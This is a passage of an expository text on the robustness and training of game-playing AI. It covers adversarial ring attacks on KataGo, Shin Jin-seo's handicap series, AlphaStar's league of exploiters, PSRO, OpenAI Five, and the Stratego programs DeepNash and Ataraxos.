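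An adversary using a ring attack beat the transformer in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The adversary had used more than four times as much computation as the transformer, so the result is weak evidence that such networks can be attacked with little computation. But most of that computation had gone into training the original adversary, and retraining it against the transformer took less computation than training the transformer. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. Convolution therefore can't be the only cause of the weakness.

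### Is self-play the cause?

Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely remaining cause. A program may explore too little when its opponent is equally strong and chooses moves the same way. It could then settle on a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails on groups that form rings, which is the kind of self-confirming error Tesauro had warned about.

Partway through its training, the adversary began to win less often against an early version of KataGo, even as it won more often against later ones. Wang and colleagues suspected that the early version judged the positions no better but made more unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, some of which happened to save its stones. If so, KataGo became easier to exploit as it stopped making such moves. These moves lose points against an equal opponent, and no opponent in KataGo's training punished it for leaving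 them out.

The nine rounds are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Nearly a fifth of KataGo's games in each defence phase were against an opponent that used rings, yet it still lost to attacks that used slightly different rings. If the only problem had been that self-play didn't supply the right positions, supplying them should have helped more. Amateurs easily learn the general rule that a surrounded ring can be captured like any other group, but KataGo seems to have learned only to recognise particular kinds of ring.

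Self-play may explain why KataGo never learned about rings, and the way neural networks generalise may explain why later training didn't carry over. Tseng and colleagues say the shared weakness could come from AlphaZero-style training or from deep learning more generally. Separating the two would require training the same network with a different method, such as against a varied population of opponents, and then attacking it with the same amount of computation, which neither team did.

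### Access and search

One objection to these results is that the attackers had unusual access. They couldn't see KataGo's weights, but they could run its network on any position and play as many games as they liked against a copy that never changed. A program that kept learning during the attack, or one that attackers could play only a few times, would be harder to beat.

The successful transfers partly answer this objection, because an attacker can find a weakness in an open program and then use it against a closed one, as players did with FineArt. But the defence experiments show that an attack on one version often fails against the next, so an attacker without access to the new version would have to hope that the old weakness was still there.

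More search also helps KataGo. Wang and colleagues took ten positions where KataGo had missed its last chance to win while searching 1,600 visits. It found a correct move in five of them with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000. However, those positions came from games against an adversary trained only against short searches. The final adversary had learned to set longer traps. When KataGo lost despite searching ten million visits, its last chance to win came an average of about 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games with less search.

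Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move and let it search each position with a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five. More search makes these losses less frequent but isn't a practical way to eliminate them, since even ten million visits takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

Training the original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, far more compute than most hobbyists have, although an earlier version with about half that training already won 94% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits with the rule against early passing. The defences made attacks less effective or increased the compute they needed. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, and they suggest looking for ways to generate those attacks with less compute.

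### Shin Jin-seo's series

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul in a series marking ten years since Lee Sedol's match with AlphaGo. Shin started each game with two handicap stones. Before the series, he said it was "currently impossible" to beat such a program in an even game (International Business Times, *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*).

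The time limits also favoured Shin. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) that he had five hours per game plus 30 seconds per move in overtime. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate during his turns.

Win-probability models put Shin's chance of winning at 99% at the start of a game, with an expected margin of about 18.5 points. He lost the first game, resigning after 245 moves because of a mistake in the lower right corner. The forecasts overstated his chances against KataGo because such models typically assume evenly matched players.

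In the second game, Shin chose a long standard opening sequence that settled about a quarter of the board in 53 moves. This left KataGo less room to create complications, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. He had planned to avoid fighting, but on move 102 he cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two. He won by 4.5 points, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* credits the cut with securing his advantage.

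In the third game he concentrated on territory and won by 11.5 points, with an estimated winning chance that never fell below 95%. Afterwards he said he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Three games are too few to show whether he could, since a 2–1 score is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

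These accounts describe ordinary strong play: preparation, a simplified opening, one well-timed fight and accurate defence of a lead. KataGo still outplayed Shin in the games he won, but not by enough to overcome his handicap. The handicap gave him an expected lead of 18.5 points, and KataGo gained back about 14 points in the second game and 7 in the third.

Shin received two stones from KataGo, whereas Pelrine gave it nine and still won with the ring attack, because KataGo treated a large group as safe when it was in danger. Pelrine's method depends on that particular error, while Shin's should work against any opponent less than two stones stronger than he is. Shin's series therefore gives a rough idea of how far KataGo is ahead of the best human player in ordinary games. The ring attack shows how badly KataGo can play in positions that ordinary games almost never reach.

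## AlphaStar and training in a population of opponents

KataGo learned almost entirely from games against itself and lost to adversaries that were not part of its training. DeepMind included adversaries in the training of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a league in which some agents learn to win in general and others learn only to exploit other agents' weaknesses.

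### Why self-play goes in circles in StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, two players collect resources, construct buildings, train armies and try to destroy all of each other's buildings. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and need different strategies. Both players act at the same time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. A game lasts about ten minutes. AlphaStar had roughly 10^26 possible actions at each step.

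Strategies often beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. In a simplified example, an early attack beats a player who has spent everything on economic growth, early defences beat the attack, and economic growth eventually beats early defences. A program that trains only against its latest version can cycle through these strategies forever.

Programs trained by self-play also have trouble discovering new strategies. Suppose a program has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, its results get worse because it doesn't yet know how to use them, so training pushes it back to ground units. It is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of correct steps needed to use aircraft well.

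Vinyals and colleagues therefore first trained a network to imitate players in the top 22%, using 971,000 recorded games. Every agent in the league began as a copy of this network. Later training penalized agents when their action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. In some games, the main agents also received extra reward for following a build order (the first 20 buildings and units) taken from a human game.

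### The three kinds of agent

The league contained twelve learning agents. Each one periodically added a copy of itself that no longer learned but remained available as an opponent.

| Agent | Number | Opponents | When it adds a frozen copy | When it goes back to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents, 50% all frozen copies, 15% old main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | every 2 billion steps | never |
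| Main exploiter | 3 | current main agents, or their frozen copies when it is losing badly | after beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | after every copy |
| League exploiter | 6 | all frozen copies | after beating every frozen copy in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | after a copy, with a probability of 25% |

The three main agents, one for each race, were the ones that later played people. They were never reset to the imitation network because they were meant to become strong against everyone. If a main agent had no forgotten opponents or strong exploiters to practise against, it used the remaining 15% of its games for self-play.

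A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the main agents, as the adversary did with KataGo, but the main agents keep learning and can correct them. It starts from the imitation network, so at first it would lose almost every game to a main agent and learn little. When its chance of winning is below 20%, it therefore plays half of its games against earlier copies of the main agents. It returns to the imitation network after each copy of it is saved, which encourages it to find a different weakness next time.

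League exploiters look for strategies that beat the whole league. Such a strategy can be fragile, because main exploiters don't train against league exploiters. It only has to reveal something that the main agents haven't learned to handle.

Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen copies. Each of the twelve agents used 32 TPUs, for a total of about 16,900 chip-days.

### Drawing opponents by win rate

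Fictitious play would give every frozen copy an equal chance of being chosen, which wastes many games on opponents that the learner almost always beats. AlphaStar instead used prioritised fictitious self-play. If the learner beats opponent B with probability x(B), the probability of drawing B is

f(x(B)) / Σ f(x(C)),

where the sum runs over all the candidate opponents C. The function f decides which opponents get priority. The default was f(x) = (1 − x)^p, where a larger p concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. Main exploiters, and main agents that were struggling, used f(x) = x(1 − x).

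Suppose there are three possible opponents, which the learner beats in 90%, 50% and 20% of games.

| Learner's win rate x | (1 − x)² | Share of games | x(1 − x) | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.09 | 18% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 28% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.64 | 71% | 0.16 | 32% |

With the squared rule, the learner spends most of its time on the opponent that beats it most often. The second rule gives the most games to evenly matched opponents, because x(1 − x) is the variance of the result, which is highest when both sides are equally likely to win. It also gives no games to an opponent that always wins, so it suits a weak learner but is a poor way to repair a serious weakness.

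The squared rule matters more in a large league. Suppose a main agent beats 899 opponents in 90% of games and always loses to one exploiter. If all opponents were equally likely, the exploiter would appear in one game out of 900, and losing to it would barely lower the agent's average win rate. Under the squared rule, the exploiter has a weight of 1 and the others have a combined weight of 8.99, so it appears in about one game in ten.

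### What each part added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the method in shorter runs, using one map and only Protoss against Protoss. They rated the agents against a fixed set of test opponents. To measure how much each agent had forgotten, they also took its lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged this over training.

The league score in the last column treats a league as one player that chooses the best mixture of its members against another population doing the same. A low score means opponents can exploit even the league's best mixture.

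| Training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions | League score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 1,519 | 46% | – |
| Past versions, equal chances | 1,143 | 69% | – |
| Past versions, weighted by win rate | 1,273 | 70% | – |
| Half self-play, half weighted past versions | 1,540 | 71% | 6% |
| The same mix, with main exploiters | 1,693 | – | 35% |
| The same mix, with both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | – | 62% |
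| Half-and-half mix without human data | 149 | – | – |

AlphaGo's training had left the value of a pool of past opponents unknown. In AlphaStar, an even mix of self-play and games against past opponents raised average strength by only 21 points over self-play alone, but it raised the average win rate against the learner's hardest earlier version from 46% to 71%. The lower rate is what one would expect from a learner that cycles between strategies.

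Training only against past versions also prevented forgetting, but the agents improved much more slowly, so the main agents still played about a third of their games against current main agents.

Exploiters improved both measures. Adding both kinds raised the rating by 284 points, which is a large gain, but it is unclear what this means in wins. The paper's rating formula uses base e, as the AlphaGo paper's does, so a 284-point lead gives the stronger agent an expected score of 67% instead of the usual 84%. The comparison may also favour the full league somewhat, because the larger leagues probably used more computation to train the extra agents, and the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run.

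Removing human data lowered the agent's rating the most, to 149 points, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. The imitation network alone reached 936, and using it only as the starting point for reinforcement learning raised the rating to 1,020. Adding the penalty for moving away from human play raised it to 1,400, and adding human build orders raised it to 1,540. Human games therefore helped mostly by keeping varied strategies available during training. Self-play without human data, which was enough in Go, fell far short in these StarCraft runs.

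### Results on the public ladder

AlphaStar played on Battle.net, where the game's publisher, Blizzard, matches players of similar rating. DeepMind limited the program to 22 actions every five seconds and made it move a camera around the map, as people do. A preliminary version with looser limits had won all ten games against the professionals Grzegorz Komincz and Dario Wünsch in December 2018. An early prototype with the camera restriction then lost one game to Komincz.

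The imitation network was rated above 84% of ranked players, and after 27 days of league training AlphaStar was in the top 0.5%. The final agents were rated 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. All three ratings were in Grandmaster, the highest league, and above those of 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes this as the first time an AI reached the top league of a widely popular esport without restrictions on the game.

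In its last 30 games with each race, AlphaStar won 25 as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg. It lost 29 of these 90 games to people, which is consistent with a very strong human player but not with a lead over people like AlphaGo Zero's in Go.

AlphaStar played on anonymous accounts, so opponents couldn't knowingly study it or practise against it. The team stopped the midpoint test early because the program's identity had become known. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ladder ratings do not directly measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar in repeated games.

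To test robustness, DeepMind also trained a separate set of agents to follow 17 chosen strategies, such as building flying units early, and kept them out of the league. The main agents beat a growing share of them as training went on. The main exploiters also became less successful, which suggests that weaknesses became harder to find, at least for exploiters with the same design and amount of training.

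Vinyals and colleagues counted the circles that remained among the frozen copies, meaning sets of three agents in which each beats the next at least 70% of the time. About 3 million circles included an exploiter, while only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Main agents were a minority, but that alone can't explain the difference. If they made up a quarter of the copies and circles formed at random, about one circle in 64 would contain only main agents, but the actual figure was about one in 15,000. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so the circles among exploiters seem to have helped the main agents improve without getting them stuck in circles too.

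### Policy-space response oracles

AlphaStar's league is related to a more general algorithm that Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call policy-space response oracles (PSRO). An "oracle" here is a learning method that finds a good response to given opponents. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give each player an initial policy, such as random play.
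2. Have all the policies play each other and record the average results in a table.
3. Use the table to choose a mixture of policies for each player.
4. Train a new policy for each player against opponents drawn from the other side's mixture.
5. Add the new policies to the population and go back to step 2.

Different mixtures in step 3 give several familiar methods. Putting all the weight on the latest policy gives repeated best responses, which can cycle. Putting equal weight on all past policies gives fictitious play. Training against the other agent while that agent is still learning gives ordinary simultaneous learning, which includes self-play.

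Another choice is the Nash equilibrium of the table. In a two-player zero-sum game with exact best responses, this version reaches an equilibrium of the full game. If a new best response can't beat the current mixture, no other strategy can, so the search ends. In the worst case, as in rock-paper-scissors, the population must first include every strategy. Neural networks find only approximate best responses, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

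The equilibrium can also give some policies no weight, so new learners never practise against them. Lanctot and colleagues avoided this by giving every policy a minimum probability. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) explains that the main agent in league training tries to beat the whole population instead of a subset selected by game theory. The league also trains several agents at once and keeps improving the main ones, whereas basic PSRO trains a new policy in each round.

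Lanctot and colleagues used cross-play to measure how much agents benefit from playing with the partners they trained with. Their test was laser tag, a game in which agents score by hitting each other with beams of light. They repeated the same training with different random seeds, then paired agents from different runs. The proportional loss is (D − O)/D, where D is the average total score for agents that trained together and O is the average for agents from different runs. On one small map, D was 30.44 and O was 20.03, a loss of 34%. On a larger map, where agents could see less of the world at once, the loss was 72%.

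A parallel version of PSRO with ten levels of policies reduced these losses to 5.5% and 15%. The agents had encountered a wider range of behaviour in training, so the behaviour of a partner or opponent from another run was less unfamiliar. On the first map, their score with familiar agents fell slightly, from 30.44 to 28.20. In two other games, there was almost no loss even with ordinary training, probably because success didn't depend much on what the other agent did.

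In a small version of poker, PSRO won more from fixed opponents than a neural version of fictitious play did, but fictitious play eventually became harder to exploit. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that PSRO's policies were better at recognising and using other players' mistakes. A varied population can therefore improve play against weak opponents without bringing the system closer to equilibrium.

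### The spinning-top account

The number of opponents a population needs depends on how many of the game's strategies beat each other in circles. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that many games people enjoy have the shape of a spinning top, if height represents skill and width represents the number of such strategies at each skill level. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to nearly everyone, and wide in the middle. It narrows again near the top because the best strategies beat most others regardless of style.

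Czarnecki and colleagues prove that games such as Go contain very long circles of strategies. Each player can send the other a code number through the order in which they place about 180 stones on their half of the board. Both players then look up the two codes in a shared table to see who should lose, and that player resigns. The table can hold any pattern of wins and losses, including a circle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Nobody trying to win would play this way, so the proof shows that Go has enormous circles among weak strategies, but it doesn't show that the game narrows at the top.

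If this account is right, a population should keep improving once it is large enough to cover the strategies at its current level of skill. Suppose that rock, paper and scissors were three equally skilled strategies within a larger game. A learner with only one past opponent could cycle through them forever. If the population contained all three, a newcomer that beat every member would have to be more skilled than they were. The population should need the most members at middling skill and fewer near the top.

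This could explain why AlphaZero succeeded without a separate pool of opponents. Its search made even an untrained network stronger, so learning may have started above the widest part of the top. AlphaStar had no such search, though imitating people let it start at a higher level than random play. Czarnecki and colleagues offer this comparison as an interpretation and didn't measure where either program started.

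The researchers tested the account on eight small games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and Go on 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 boards, and on the results from AlphaStar's league. For each small game, they created up to 2,000 players by varying how far a search program looked ahead and its random choices. Some of these players tried to lose. Each pair of players then played each other, taking turns to go first.

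To find the levels of skill, Czarnecki and colleagues computed the equilibrium of the results table and put every strategy in it into the first group. They removed that group and repeated the calculation until no strategies were left. In all nine cases, the groups were largest at intermediate skill and smaller at low and high skill.

They tested the prediction about population size on the same tables. Each population began with the weakest players. At every step, the program replaced the oldest member with the weakest available player that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through strategies, but in almost every case those above a critical size reached the strongest ones. No population size was enough in an artificial game made only of cycles, while a single opponent was enough in one with a perfect ranking.

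These results support the prediction in small games, but the test didn't train any neural networks. The program only selected existing players from a table, so the test can't show how large a population a real training run needs. The method of creating players may also have affected the shape, since strong search programs tend to agree on the best moves in a tiny game.

The StarCraft result is weaker evidence about the game itself. AlphaStar's later agents trained to beat its earlier ones, which builds a ranking into the data, and Czarnecki and colleagues say the shape reflects the league more than StarCraft. The account also doesn't apply to every game. In Blotto, where players secretly divide units among several fields, and in a three-card version of poker, the groups kept growing as skill increased, because strong players need to mix more strategies to stay unpredictable.

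### OpenAI Five's simpler mixture

OpenAI trained a program called OpenAI Five to play another complex video game, Dota 2, without a league of specialists. In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy a structure in each other's base, and each player controls a character called a hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Five copies of the same network controlled the heroes on each team.

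AlphaStar did poorly without human games. OpenAI Five used none, but its developers helped it in other ways. It received rewards during the game for events such as collecting resources, hand-written rules decided which items to buy, and it played only 17 of Dota's 117 heroes. Training varied the heroes and items at random, so even copies of the same network had to play many different kinds of game. Dota and StarCraft also differ, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of help mattered most.

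In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost two of three games to Team Secret, a professional team, and then both of its games at The International, Dota's world championship. It won its next 12 recorded games against professional teams, the last two in April 2019 against OG, the reigning world champions. By then it had trained for ten months.

Five days after OpenAI Five beat OG, OpenAI let the public play against it. Over four days, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games, and OpenAI Five won 99.4% of them, including 3,140 games that were counted as wins because people abandoned them. Without those games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

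Twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI Five a total of 42 times, so at least one team won more than once. If every team had played the average of 2.3 games and had the same small chance of winning each time, repeated wins would have been very rare. Some teams may have been unusually strong, played many more games, or found a weakness they could use again. Berner and colleagues don't explain how the teams won, though Czarnecki and colleagues mention exploits that people found in OpenAI Five.

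In the public games, people knew they were playing OpenAI Five and could try again, unlike AlphaStar's opponents in its anonymous ladder games. OpenAI Five did well on average, but the test was short, and a weakness known to only a few teams would hardly affect the overall win rate.

A second training run also showed that the program could beat the world champions without being close to optimal. OpenAI trained a new agent from scratch with the final settings, using about a fifth of the original computation. It won more than 98% of its games against the first run's final version. The new agent learned through general self-play rather than by training only against one target, as KataGo's adversary did, so its wins probably reflect a real improvement in play. Games against past versions and a few thousand human teams had not shown how much room for improvement remained.

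### Reducing the cost of a league

Leagues need a lot of computation because exploiters must train long enough to catch up with main agents that keep improving. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to repeat AlphaStar's method with less computation. Giving exploiters as many steps as AlphaStar's would have taken more than ten days per training period and left too few opponents in the league. With shorter periods, the exploiters were too weak to challenge the main agent, and they fell further behind as training continued. A league with all the right roles can therefore still provide little protection if its exploiters are undertrained.

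*Minimax Exploiter* (2023) tries to reduce this problem by training exploiters with less data. PSRO has a similar problem, because every new policy needs its own training run and then more games to fill in the results table. With 900 policies, the table has about 400,000 pairings. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) removes game simulation from the procedure, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) uses joint experience to train responses with fewer samples.

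*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) replaces the neural networks in the population with programs written by large language models. People can read a program's strategy instead of inferring it from a network's games. The paper builds on work such as a 2025 demonstration in which Yoram Bachrach and colleagues combined code-writing language models with self-play to refine game strategies.

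## Stratego and self-play with hidden information

AlphaStar trained in a league of rivals partly because self-play can cycle through the same strategies. DeepNash, which Google DeepMind presented in 2022, learned the board game Stratego by playing only itself, with a modified reward that stops this cycling. In October 2026 a university team described Ataraxos in *Nature*. Ataraxos used a related method, cost far less to train and beat the most successful human Stratego player.

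In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on one side of a 10 by 10 board. Each player sees where the enemy pieces stand but not what they are. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both, and the lower-ranking piece usually leaves the board. Capturing the enemy Flag wins the game. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), who built Ataraxos, note in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the pieces can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways, while a player in Texas hold'em poker can hold only 1,326 different hands. The best poker programs keep track of all the hands a player might hold, which is impossible in Stratego.

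### A bluffing game with two cards

A much smaller game shows why AlphaGo's method doesn't carry over. Two players each put one coin in the pot. The bettor draws a high or a low card with equal probability and looks at it. With the high card, the bettor always bets a second coin. With the low card, the bettor can give up and lose one coin, or bluff by betting anyway. After a bet, the opponent, who hasn't seen the card, can fold and lose one coin, or call by matching the bet. If the opponent calls, the bettor wins two coins with the high card and loses two with the low card.

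If the opponent calls with probability c, a bluff earns an average of 1 − 3c coins, which is +1 if the opponent never calls and −2 if they always do. Similarly, calling a bet loses the opponent 2 coins if the bettor never bluffs, but breaks even on average if the bettor always bluffs. The opponent sees the same position in both cases, so a value network that takes only the visible position as input has no single correct number to learn. As Sokota and colleagues point out, the value of a decision depends on how the players would have acted earlier if their hidden information had been different.

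At the Nash equilibrium, the bettor bluffs with one third of low cards and the opponent calls two thirds of bets. A bluff then earns an average of 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 2 = −1, the same as giving up. Three bets in four come from the high card, so a call earns an average of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 2 = −1, the same as folding. The bettor wins an average of a third of a coin per game. A bettor who always bluffs or never bluffs wins nothing on average against an opponent who notices and adjusts.

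The program could not solve this by guessing the hidden card and then running a search like AlphaGo's, because that search assumes both players see everything. The simulated opponent would see when the program's card was low and call, so a bluff would always appear to lose two coins and the program would never bluff. A real opponent could then fold to every bet.

Ordinary self-play has trouble learning how often to bluff. If the opponent folds too often, the bettor learns to bluff more. The opponent then learns to call more, so the bettor learns to bluff less, and the opponent goes back to folding. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) proved in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* that a standard family of learning rules keeps returning close to where it started in games like this. The average strategy over time approaches equilibrium, but averaging neural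 networks is hard.

### A penalty for leaving the reference

Perolat and colleagues' remedy, which DeepNash later used under the name Regularised Nash Dynamics, is to replace the reward r with

r − η log(π(a)/μ(a)) + η log(π′(a′)/μ′(a′)).

Here π(a) is the player's current probability of choosing action a, and μ(a) is its probability under a fixed reference policy. The symbols with a prime are the same quantities for the opponent, and η sets the size of the penalty. Suppose η is 0.1, the reference policy bluffs half the time and the bettor now bluffs 80% of the time. Bluffing then costs the bettor 0.1 × log(0.8/0.5) = 0.047 coins, while giving up earns a bonus of 0.092 coins. The opponent receives the opposite amounts, so the game remains zero-sum.

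Without the penalty, each player's adjustment depends only on what the other is doing, and the pair can circle the equilibrium at the same distance forever. The penalty pulls them inward. Perolat and colleagues define a measure of distance from the equilibrium of the altered game and show that it keeps shrinking, at a rate of at least η times the remaining difference between the policies. The players therefore settle at a fixed point, where each action's probability is proportional to μ(a) × e^(q(a)/η) and q(a) is the action's average reward before the penalty.

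This fixed point is not quite the equilibrium of the original game, because the reference still pulls the players toward itself. The method therefore makes the fixed point the new reference and repeats the training. In the bluffing game, let b be the probability of bluffing with a low card and c the probability of calling. Averaged over both cards, planning to bluff is worth 1 − 1.5c more than planning to give up, and planning to call is worth 1.5b − 0.5 more than planning to fold. With η = 0.1, the fixed points are as follows.

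| Stage | Reference (bluff, call) | Fixed point (bluff, call) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 50% | 38.9%, 69.7% |
| 2 | 38.9%, 69.7% | 32.9%, 68.4% |
| 3 | 32.9%, 68.4% | 32.8%, 66.7% |
| 4 | 32.8%, 66.7% | 33.3%, 66.5% |

After four stages, both probabilities are within 0.2 percentage points of the equilibrium. With the penalty, the newest version itself approaches equilibrium, so the program doesn't need a store of old opponents like AlphaStar's. It keeps only one earlier policy, which it never plays against. However, the proof assumes exact rewards and smooth learning, and neither assumption holds for a neural network trained on sampled games.

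### DeepNash's results

DeepNash chose its moves directly from its network. Google DeepMind (2022) explained that Stratego has too many possible continuations for Monte Carlo tree search.

DeepNash beat the best earlier Stratego programs, but those programs had barely reached amateur level. Sokota and colleagues later found that Ataraxos won 97 to 99 out of 100 games against each of five such programs, and they consider this benchmark useful only as a sanity check.

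In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games against people on the website Gravon and ranked among the site's top three players. Sokota and colleagues argue that these opponents were far below the top human level, because most strong players had already left the site. The opponents also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. In a demonstration at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9. Most of the highest-ranked players who challenged it won, including Pim Niemeijer.

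### How Ataraxos learns

Ataraxos has one network that arranges the pieces and another that moves them. Both started from scratch and learned from 163 million games of self-play. As with DeepNash, training penalizes the move network for deviating from a reference policy, but Ataraxos uses a fixed reference that picks a movable piece at random and then one of that piece's moves at random. Instead of updating the reference, training reduces the penalty's weight from 0.05 to about 0.002 over the run and shrinks the learning steps along with it.

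In the bluffing game, players trained with a fixed reference and a fixed penalty would end up at the first row of the table, bluffing too often. Reducing the penalty brings the fixed point closer to equilibrium. *NashDreamer* (2026), which compares the two methods, reports no known proof that learning converges when the penalty shrinks this way, so Ataraxos has a weaker theoretical basis than DeepNash.

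Sokota and colleagues found that reducing the penalty too slowly left the program weak. Reducing it too quickly gave fast early gains, but then the program's choices lost their randomness, and it stopped improving and often became easy to exploit. In the final run, they saved 22 versions and played every pair against each other for at least 2,000 games. Later versions generally beat earlier ones, with no sign of the large cycles that ordinary self-play can produce.

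The program also discarded at least three quarters of its training data. It estimated how much better or worse each move had turned out than expected, and trained only on the moves with the largest differences. This made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast and, to the researchers' surprise, improved the final playing strength.

### Search with a second network for the hidden pieces

After self-play, the team trained a belief network to estimate the opponent's hidden pieces. Self-play games provide the correct answers, since the computer knows where every piece is. During a match, Ataraxos uses this network in a search before each move:

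1. The belief network draws possible identities for the opponent's hidden pieces. With 25 legal moves, it would draw about 40 versions of the board.
2. For every legal move and every version, the move network plays both sides until 40 moves have been made, then predicts the result.
3. The program averages these predictions to get a value q(a) for each legal move a.
4. It picks a move at random, with probability proportional to [e^q(a) × ρ(a)^α × π(a)^β]^(1/(α+β)).

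In the last step, ρ is the random reference policy, π is the move network's policy, α is 0.002 and β is 0.02. A value difference of 0.02 equals one percentage point in winning chance. If two moves are equally likely under both policies but differ in value by that much, the search makes the better one about 2.5 times as likely as the other, so it favours better moves but keeps its choices random.

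The simulated opponent in the second step has only the information a real opponent would have. It can't tell which of Ataraxos's pieces are strong, so bluffs can work in the simulation, unlike in a search with all the pieces face up.

Search raised Ataraxos's Elo rating by 123 points, from 2,095 to 2,218. AlphaGo Zero gained far more from search in Go, although good play in Stratego is partly random, which compresses differences in rating. Ataraxos's search is also limited by design, because it imitates a single step of training. Without the term that keeps the search close to the move network, the program's rating fell to 1,733, far below its rating without search. Sokota and colleagues attribute this to the search exploiting quirks of the move network that other opponents don't share, which is also the usual danger in self-play training.

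### Comparing the two programs

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | about 50 billion |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months | 16 H100 GPUs for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| Search during play | none | 1,000 simulations, about 1.3 seconds per move |
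| World championship demonstration | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

Each cost estimate covers only the final training run, and DeepNash's training time is based on one developer's recollection, but the difference is too large for these uncertainties to explain. Part of it comes from Ataraxos's simulator, which processes about 10 million board positions per second, but Ataraxos also needed only about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash. Search probably isn't the main reason for Ataraxos's lead, since it had only a modest effect on the rating.

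Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match between Ataraxos and DeepNash, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. The two demonstrations suggest that Ataraxos is stronger, although different people took part in each.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) also supports the idea that fairly simple self-play can handle hidden information. It describes a program for an online strategy game, trained in seven days on four GPUs with only wins and losses as the reward. The program ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

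### The match with Pim Niemeijer

Niemeijer has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. According to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*, he played Ataraxos in July 2025. They played 20 games over three weeks on the website Strategus, and each player had 15 minutes per game plus 3 free seconds per move. Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

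Ataraxos won 15 games against Pim Niemeijer, lost 1 and drew 4. If the two had been equally strong and the games independent, Ataraxos would have won at least 15 of the 16 decisive games only about once in 3,900 matches. The games were not independent, because Niemeijer could change his approach after each one. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so any weakness he found would still be there in the next game. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had also worked on DeepNash, considered this a large handicap for the program, according to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the developers' archive of the games.

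Players noticed that Ataraxos's moves revealed little about its pieces, and that it used some bluffs people consider too risky. Gabriele Farina, one of the developers, said in remarks published in Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) that a person may become alarmed when their most valuable piece is exposed, for example, but Ataraxos doesn't overreact and reveal other hidden information.

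Games in a faster version of Stratego, with eight pieces per side, provide some evidence about how well a human can adapt to Ataraxos. Niemeijer first played 50 games against the program without search, winning 21, losing 26 and drawing 3. He then played 50 against the version with search, which arranged its pieces by the same method. He did worse despite his experience, with 14 wins, 31 losses and 5 draws, which suggests that the benefit of search outweighed whatever he had learned about the program.

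### How exploitable is Ataraxos?

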